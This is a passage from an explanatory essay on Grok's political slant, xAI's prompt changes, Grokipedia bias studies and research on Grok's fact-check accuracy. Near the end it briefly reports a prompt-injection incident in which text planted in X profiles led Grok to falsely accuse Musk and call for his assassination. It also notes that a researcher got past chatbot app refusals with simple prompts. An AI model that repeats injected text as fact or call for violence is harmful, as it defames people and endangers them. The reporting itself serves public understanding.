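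For the same reason, the test cannot measure what retraining did. xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 in the middle of the period, and reapplying old prompts does not recreate an old model. The test also leaves out the thread that the reply bot reads on X and the posts it would have found at the time. A reconstruction based on the public record would omit any instruction that was never made public, such as the one about offending people. The answers cannot show who at xAI chose the new wording, or why.

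The third that moved left is harder to explain. The Times saw it as a sign of the limits Musk faces in altering Grok. A short instruction to be politically incorrect does not specify a position on abortion, so the model's answer depends on its training and may not be what the instruction's writer intended.

The article's best-known example shows how quickly an answer could change. In July a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it by morning. After the fix, Grok answered the same question with "low fertility rates", which WUSF (2025) notes is in line with Musk's own campaign for more births. On 11 July xAI added instructions for Grok to be more independent and not to "blindly trust" mainstream media. These could explain why it dropped misinformation, a favourite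 topic of those media, but not why it chose birth rates. Both answers are opinions that can't be fact-checked. The example matters because Musk objected to the first opinion and Grok then gave users one that he holds.

### Praise for Musk, and Grokipedia

In November 2025, days after the release of Grok 4.1, users shared Grok replies describing Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and as one of the greatest minds in history. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to trick the model. Some users were trying to get absurd compliments out of Grok, but a year earlier the replies that went viral had described Musk as a spreader of misinformation.

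xAI had meanwhile launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes and that Musk's company presents as less biased than Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians five days after the November 2026 midterm elections. A language classifier estimated, for every sentence, how likely its author was to support conservatives and how likely to support liberals. The difference between the two, averaged over a biography, gave its lean.

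In an earlier round in February, 89 percent of Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with only 53 percent of Democratic ones. The average shift was 0.126 for Republicans and almost zero for Democrats, and the results were nearly the same in November. Koch and Posztos attribute the gap to ideology. They had scores for 1,022 politicians based on votes in Congress, ranging from roughly −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative. As the scores rose, biographies moved to the right about twice as steeply on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia placed the most liberal politicians further left and the most conservative further right.

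They conclude that Grokipedia moves politicians on both sides further from the centre and does not favour a party. That is a little too generous, because by their own estimates a politician in the exact centre still shifts right by 0.067, and the shift turns left only below a score of about −0.3. They found no sign that Grokipedia favours Musk's political allies. Republicans in races where his America PAC had spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172, and Republicans in similarly contested races without its money shifted by 0.156, a difference that chance could easily explain. The classifier cannot fully distinguish text that takes a politician's side from text that merely describes the politician's positions.

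### Grok in 2026

By 2026 xAI was openly advertising Grok's politics. A company spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence" (Miller 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). Musk praised it for answering "No" when asked whether America is on stolen land. Other posts showed it answering "No" when asked whether Trump is racist and "yes" when asked whether he was right to attack Iran. Yet a prompt xAI published in 2025 allowed Grok to ignore users who tried to force a partisan answer or a fixed format on a subjective political question.

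In a Washington Post test covered in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any of the five other models. But 40 percent of its answers contained only left-leaning arguments, a larger share than contained only right-leaning ones. On trans rights, where Grok's answers had annoyed conservatives in 2023 and 2025, it now gave only right-leaning arguments, in line with Musk's position.

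In October 2026, the company Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University asked Grok 4.7 through the API whom to vote for in nearly 500 races, requiring it to name one candidate. Grok picked the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97 percent. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the consumer apps refused to answer, although Parikh got around this with simple prompts.

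The researchers then repeated 30 of the races without web search. GPT still chose the Democrat 24 times. Grok declined to choose in 27 races and picked the Democrat in the other three. Its tendency to pick Republicans therefore depended on what it searched for and found. With search on, it had cited a conservative Christian voter guide in 39 percent of its answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a pro-Trump group, in 23 percent. Grok's searches had once turned up newspaper articles critical of Musk, but in this test they turned up sources that favoured his party.

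Convovo also found hidden text in some requests to Grok through its API. One request included about 1,240 extra tokens, or word fragments, that users could neither see nor remove. That is enough for several hundred words of instructions, but nobody outside xAI knows what the text contains. The reply bot on X may use different hidden text.

The company's own documents do not settle what governs @grok. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the AI business now publishes under the name SpaceXSI. In its list of announcements, SpaceXSI (2026) records that Grok 4.5 came to X on 22 July and that Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September as a model for "coding and knowledge work". No entry up to mid-October names the model that writes the public replies. (The "Grok Bot" that appears throughout the list is a separate product, a team of software agents for office work.)

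The bot's current instructions are just as uncertain. xAI publishes a collection on GitHub that it describes as the prompts for its chat assistant and "the `@grok` bot on X". In late October 2025, the latest update was from 2 September, before the release of Grok 4 Fast. The collection was still online in May 2026, when SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* listed it. A month earlier, Willison (2026) had called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat systems, so he evidently did not count xAI's collection. The published files show what xAI told the reply bot in 2025 but are weak evidence of what it tells the bot now.

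### The argument from the owner's power

These episodes support an argument against seeing Grok as a rebel, even if its answers are right. Whoever controls the prompt can change Grok's answers overnight, and people at xAI have done so repeatedly, sometimes right after Musk complained. An accurate reply about Musk therefore shows only that xAI has not yet changed that answer. Similarly, a newspaper that prints a true story about its owner still belongs to him. The writer Max Read, whom Platformer quotes, made the same comparison after the "white genocide" replies, arguing that an AI "we know how to control" deserves the suspicion people bring to any newspaper or cable channel.

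Platformer's Casey Newton went further, writing that chatbots "ultimately" express "what their creators tell them to". Later evidence supports a weaker claim. A third of the answers in the Times test moved away from Musk's politics, and Grok 4.3 still made left-leaning arguments after three years of his complaints. Musk's control is clumsy, and he often fails to get the answer he wants, but he can keep trying and Grok cannot stop him.

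The argument also applies to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose owners can rewrite their prompts just as easily. Chowdhury thinks other companies are having the same conversations about steering their models, and that Musk just talks about it publicly. Because he often objects to individual answers in public, the owner's influence is easier to document at xAI than elsewhere.

xAI's answer is that it wants Grok to be politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking", and that anyone can check its instructions. "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason," its co-founder Igor Babuschkin had written in February 2025, in a post that Willison quotes. He argued that users should be able to see what xAI asks Grok to do. This openness has had real value, since users could read the July instructions within days and connect them to what Grok was writing. It has also had gaps, from the missing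 line in the MechaHitler affair to the hidden tokens of 2026, and published prompts reveal nothing about changes made in training. Even a complete and current set would only let users see what Musk's company had changed. The decision to change it would still be the company's.

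## How accurate and how partisan Grok's fact-checks have been (2025 to 2026)

Republicans ask Grok for fact-checks much more often than Democrats do. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers the English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and to the bot run by Perplexity, a rival AI company, between February and September 2025. Perplexity's requests came more from Democrats. Because both bots answer on X, the platform's mix of users can't explain the difference, and people seem to choose their bot partly along party lines.

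The paper's February 2026 version counted 1,671,841 requests, or 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, a separate study of Grok's verdicts, report that the September 2026 version, retitled *Fact-checking using AI*, counts 1,555,275.

In the February version, users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans than posts by Democrats. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. Conservatives who complained in 2025 that Grok kept contradicting their side had therefore noticed a real pattern, but the pattern alone does not show that Grok is biased.

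### What unequal "false" rates can and cannot show

Suppose users ask Grok about 100 posts by Republicans and 100 by Democrats, and it marks 60 of the Republican posts and 40 of the Democratic posts as false. If exactly those posts are false, Grok made no mistakes, and the gap exists because more of the Republican posts were false.

If 50 posts on each side were false instead, Grok could still mark 60 Republican and 40 Democratic posts false by catching all 50 false Republican posts, wrongly rejecting 10 true ones, and letting 10 false Democratic posts pass. The totals would be the same as before, but Grok would be biased against Republicans. Equal totals can also hide bias. If 60 Republican and 40 Democratic posts were false and Grok marked 50 of each as false, it would be favoring Republicans.

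To tell these cases apart, someone other than Grok has to judge whether each post is true. Researchers can then compare how often Grok calls each party's true posts false and its false posts true.

Perplexity's ratings are one possible outside check on Grok's. The two gave the same rating on 52.6 percent of the posts that both had rated, contradicted each other on 13.6 percent, and differed by less on the remaining third. Perplexity also rated Republican posts inaccurate more often than Democratic ones, so the partisan gap is unlikely to be specific to Grok.

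It could still reflect a shared bias, because the two models may have learned from similar text and may find the same articles when they search. They have also shared mistakes. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a false story spread that flight data showed Chinese cargo planes bringing military aid to Iran, and NewsGuard found that both bots had confirmed it on X. Conservatives also have evidence for a shared political lean. Issues & Insights (2026), a conservative opinion site, lists several studies that found leading chatbots left-leaning, including one from 2025 in which Republicans, independents and Democrats all perceived the slant. These studies measure the slant of answers on political issues, not errors in fact-checks, but they make a shared bias plausible.

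### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues also compared Grok with human fact-checkers. In the February version, which used 100 posts, the Grok bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time, while they agreed with one another 64.0 percent of the time. For the September version, three hired professionals rated each of 188 posts. According to Wack and Warren, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time in that version, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time.

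In the newer figures, Grok agrees with professional fact-checkers almost as much as they agree with each other. The gap narrowed mainly because the fact-checkers agreed with each other less, and less because Grok agreed with them more. The newer figure may also overstate how much the public bot agrees with fact-checkers, since the February version found that Grok models queried directly through the API agreed with them more than the bot on X did.

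Experts would evidently disagree about many of the posts, which limits how well any fact-checker can score. Grok's rate of 57.9 percent therefore doesn't mean that it was wrong about the other 42 percent, since by that standard each professional would be wrong about 41 percent of the time.

High agreement with fact-checkers would not rule out bias either. In the invented example where Grok is biased, it is right about 180 of the 200 posts, or 90 percent, but all 20 mistakes favour Democrats, which the overall rate does not show. Splitting 188 posts by party and by whether they are true leaves an average of 47 in each group, too few to detect a modest difference. If the fact-checkers lean left, as many conservatives believe, a chatbot that always agreed with them would lean left too.

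Evidence from 2026 complicates the charge of left-wing bias. In May the company Forum AI published a test of Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reported that the other three chatbots' biased answers leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. This does not contradict the 2025 result, because Forum AI tested general news questions a year after the replies that made Grok famous. xAI had rewritten Grok's political instructions several times in between.

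### Whom the fact-checks persuade

Renault and colleagues showed chatbot fact-checks to 1,592 Americans in a preregistered experiment. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in comparable studies.

When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, however, Republicans and Democrats responded to it differently. Perplexity's name had no such effect. Corrections usually work about equally well across party lines, which *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) calls one of the most surprising and promising results in the field. Grok seems to be an exception because people associate it with a political side. A correct fact-check can therefore lose some of its effect because it came from Grok, and making Grok more accurate would not solve that.

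### Grok confirms about as often as it denies

Nearly all of Grok's replies that went viral in 2025 contradicted somebody, but its ordinary replies are more evenly divided. Wack and Warren randomly sampled 10 percent of the replies on X from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained a phrase such as "is this true", which gave them 47,899 queries. They then dropped queries about deleted posts and about posts that were themselves replies, and used a language model to sort Grok's answers.

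Grok gave a clear true or false verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4 percent of them true. Of all the posts it answered, it judged 40.0 percent true, 37.9 percent false and 20.0 percent mixed, and declined to judge the rest. The share of "true" verdicts hardly varied by subject, and was 52.0 percent for politics and government. Professional fact-checkers mostly choose doubtful claims to check, and in a database of 39 fact-checking organisations, only 8 percent of verdicts were "true".

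Wack and Warren did not establish how many of Grok's verdicts were right, but they had Perplexity's model judge a sample of the same posts. Where it reached a conclusion, its verdicts matched 84.2 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 percent of its "false" ones. Those rates are far above the 52.6 percent in the other study, probably in part because they exclude inconclusive posts. Wack and Warren also did not separate Republican from Democratic posters, so their even split does not show whether Grok treated the two groups equally.

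Of the queries, 24.4 percent were rhetorical or contained no question. Some users tag Grok to mock the person who posted. Excluding those queries raises the share of "true" verdicts only slightly, to 53.2 percent.

Readers usually can't check how Grok reached its verdict. Grok named a source or gave a link in 30.4 percent of its answers, referred vaguely to reports or searches in 59.8 percent, and offered no evidence in 9.8 percent.

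Yet for most of the questioned posts, Grok's answer is the only correction or confirmation readers get. Only 3.3 percent of the posts carried a Community Note, which typically appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. Grok may also be drawing volunteers away from Community Notes. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, which found that contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the levels projected from the earlier trend in the three months after the bot's launch.

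### Mistakes about photos and footage

Several of Grok's best-documented errors concern images. In June 2025 Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, posted photos of National Guard soldiers sleeping on floors after Trump sent them to Los Angeles. Grok said the photos probably came from Afghanistan in 2021. PolitiFact found that they were genuine, according to Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds*.

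Later that year, X users relied on Grok to accuse the news channel MSNBC of passing off footage from 2017 as a new protest against Trump. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation* explains that the footage was from 2025. The 2017 Women's March took place at the same location, but the trees had a different amount of foliage then. Both errors made Trump's critics look like liars, the opposite of what one would expect from a chatbot that favours the left.

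Other errors had no obvious partisan direction. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, which studies disinformation, analysed about 130,000 posts for *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). It found that Grok's verifications were sometimes inaccurate and sometimes contradicted each other, at a time when fake footage of strikes was spreading widely on X.

The problem persisted in newer versions. In September 2026 Grok repeatedly called an altered photo from Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping authentic. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the photo, and Microsoft's Copilot answered that it had too little evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). Those chatbots are not reliable either. In February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began putting neutrally worded questions to Grok, Gemini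 and ChatGPT about claims it was about to check, and it found multiple errors.

Journalists and fact-checkers look for striking mistakes, so these cases can't show how often Grok errs. In Wack and Warren's data, only 5 percent of queries were disputes over whether an image or video was authentic, while almost 90 percent were about factual claims. Grok could be poor at judging images and videos but decent at checking factual claims. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* advises against trusting it on a single fast-moving story or an image from a conflict, but says its assessments "may be more right than wrong at scale".

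### "Mostly accurate", then "Yes"

On 8 November 2026, Musk replied to a meme about "white guilt" from @VladTheInflator and asked Grok whether the meme's claims were true. Grok called them "mostly accurate". Landymore (2026), in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*, writes that the meme played down the Atlantic slave trade and spread racist myths about slavery in Africa.

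Another user then asked Grok whether Musk was replying to a Nazi account. Grok answered "Yes" and quoted the account's posts, including one saying that being called a Nazi "feels like a compliment". In another reply, it said Musk had replied to and reposted the account several times before.

Grok's reply to Musk largely endorsed the meme, although the headline credits Grok with calling out its owner. A verdict like "mostly accurate" suits a meme badly, because each figure can be correct while the selection gives a false picture. If Landymore's description is right, Grok missed what was wrong with the meme. The second answer has better support. People can argue over where the label "Nazi" applies, but Grok gave the statements it based the label on, and anyone on X could look them up.

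The two answers also differ because Musk asked about the meme's claims and the other user asked about its author, so Grok could give both without contradicting itself. Within the same thread, Grok gave one answer that suited Musk and another that embarrassed him.

Three months earlier, in August 2026, Grok falsely accused Musk of viewing child sexual abuse material and called for his assassination. Users had planted the text in their X profiles, and Grok repeated it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it, so that the model follows or repeats it.

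InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026) reported that when users asked Grok about the accusation, it said there was no evidence for it and attributed it to prompt injection. That explanation comes from Grok itself, but the wording in the profiles supports it. Anyone who took every attack on Musk as a sign of Grok's honesty would also have to believe the August accusation. The November answer differs because it quoted posts readers could find.

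### Does competition make chatbots accurate?

The philosopher Dan Williams has offered an explanation for why Grok so often agrees with experts Musk distrusts. In a passage quoted by Roper (2026) in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, he argues that social media moved influence from experts to the public, while large language models are "a technocratising force" that moves it back. Chatbot companies compete for users who want reliable answers, so a company that bent its model far from the evidence would have a worse product. Williams uses Grok as a test case. According to *Musk tried to build an anti-woke AI*, Hvylya's summary of his essay, Grok converged with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini even though Musk tried to steer it elsewhere.

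Some evidence fits this well. In a study covered in PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding*, Grok's verdicts on contested claims were close to those of other leading chatbots. Rayner, one of the researchers, had not expected Grok to be "so definite" about human-caused climate change or Trump's dishonesty. Grok's business version was relatively neutral in the New York Times test, which also fits, since paying companies have a strong reason to want neutrality.

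But competition may not have caused the convergence, because similar training text would make chatbots resemble each other anyway. Users also don't always reward accuracy. They notice when code fails, but may never find out that a pleasing answer about politics is false. In its "non-woke" advertising, xAI assumes that some customers want a political slant.

The chatbots have not converged on political choices. In the October 2026 test of nearly 500 midterm races, Grok and OpenAI's model named the same candidate less than 10 percent of the time, Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reported. Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Competition may keep Grok close to the evidence on vaccines or climate, where a wrong answer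 is easy to expose, but still leave xAI free to choose how Grok's voting advice leans.

According to Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus*, Williams also warns that expert opinion is often biased and that relying on a few chatbots could reduce the diversity of views. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* also describes AI as a centralising technology, and its examples show the benefit. In a single day, users asked Grok whether air-conditioning firms mark up refrigerant by at least 1,000 percent (true) and whether Keir Starmer and Bill Gates were trying to eliminate livestock by 2030 (false). Millions of people getting the same correct answer is better than a feed full of rumours. But if that answer is wrong, as it was about the Chinese cargo planes, they are all misinformed, and asking a second chatbot may not reveal the error.
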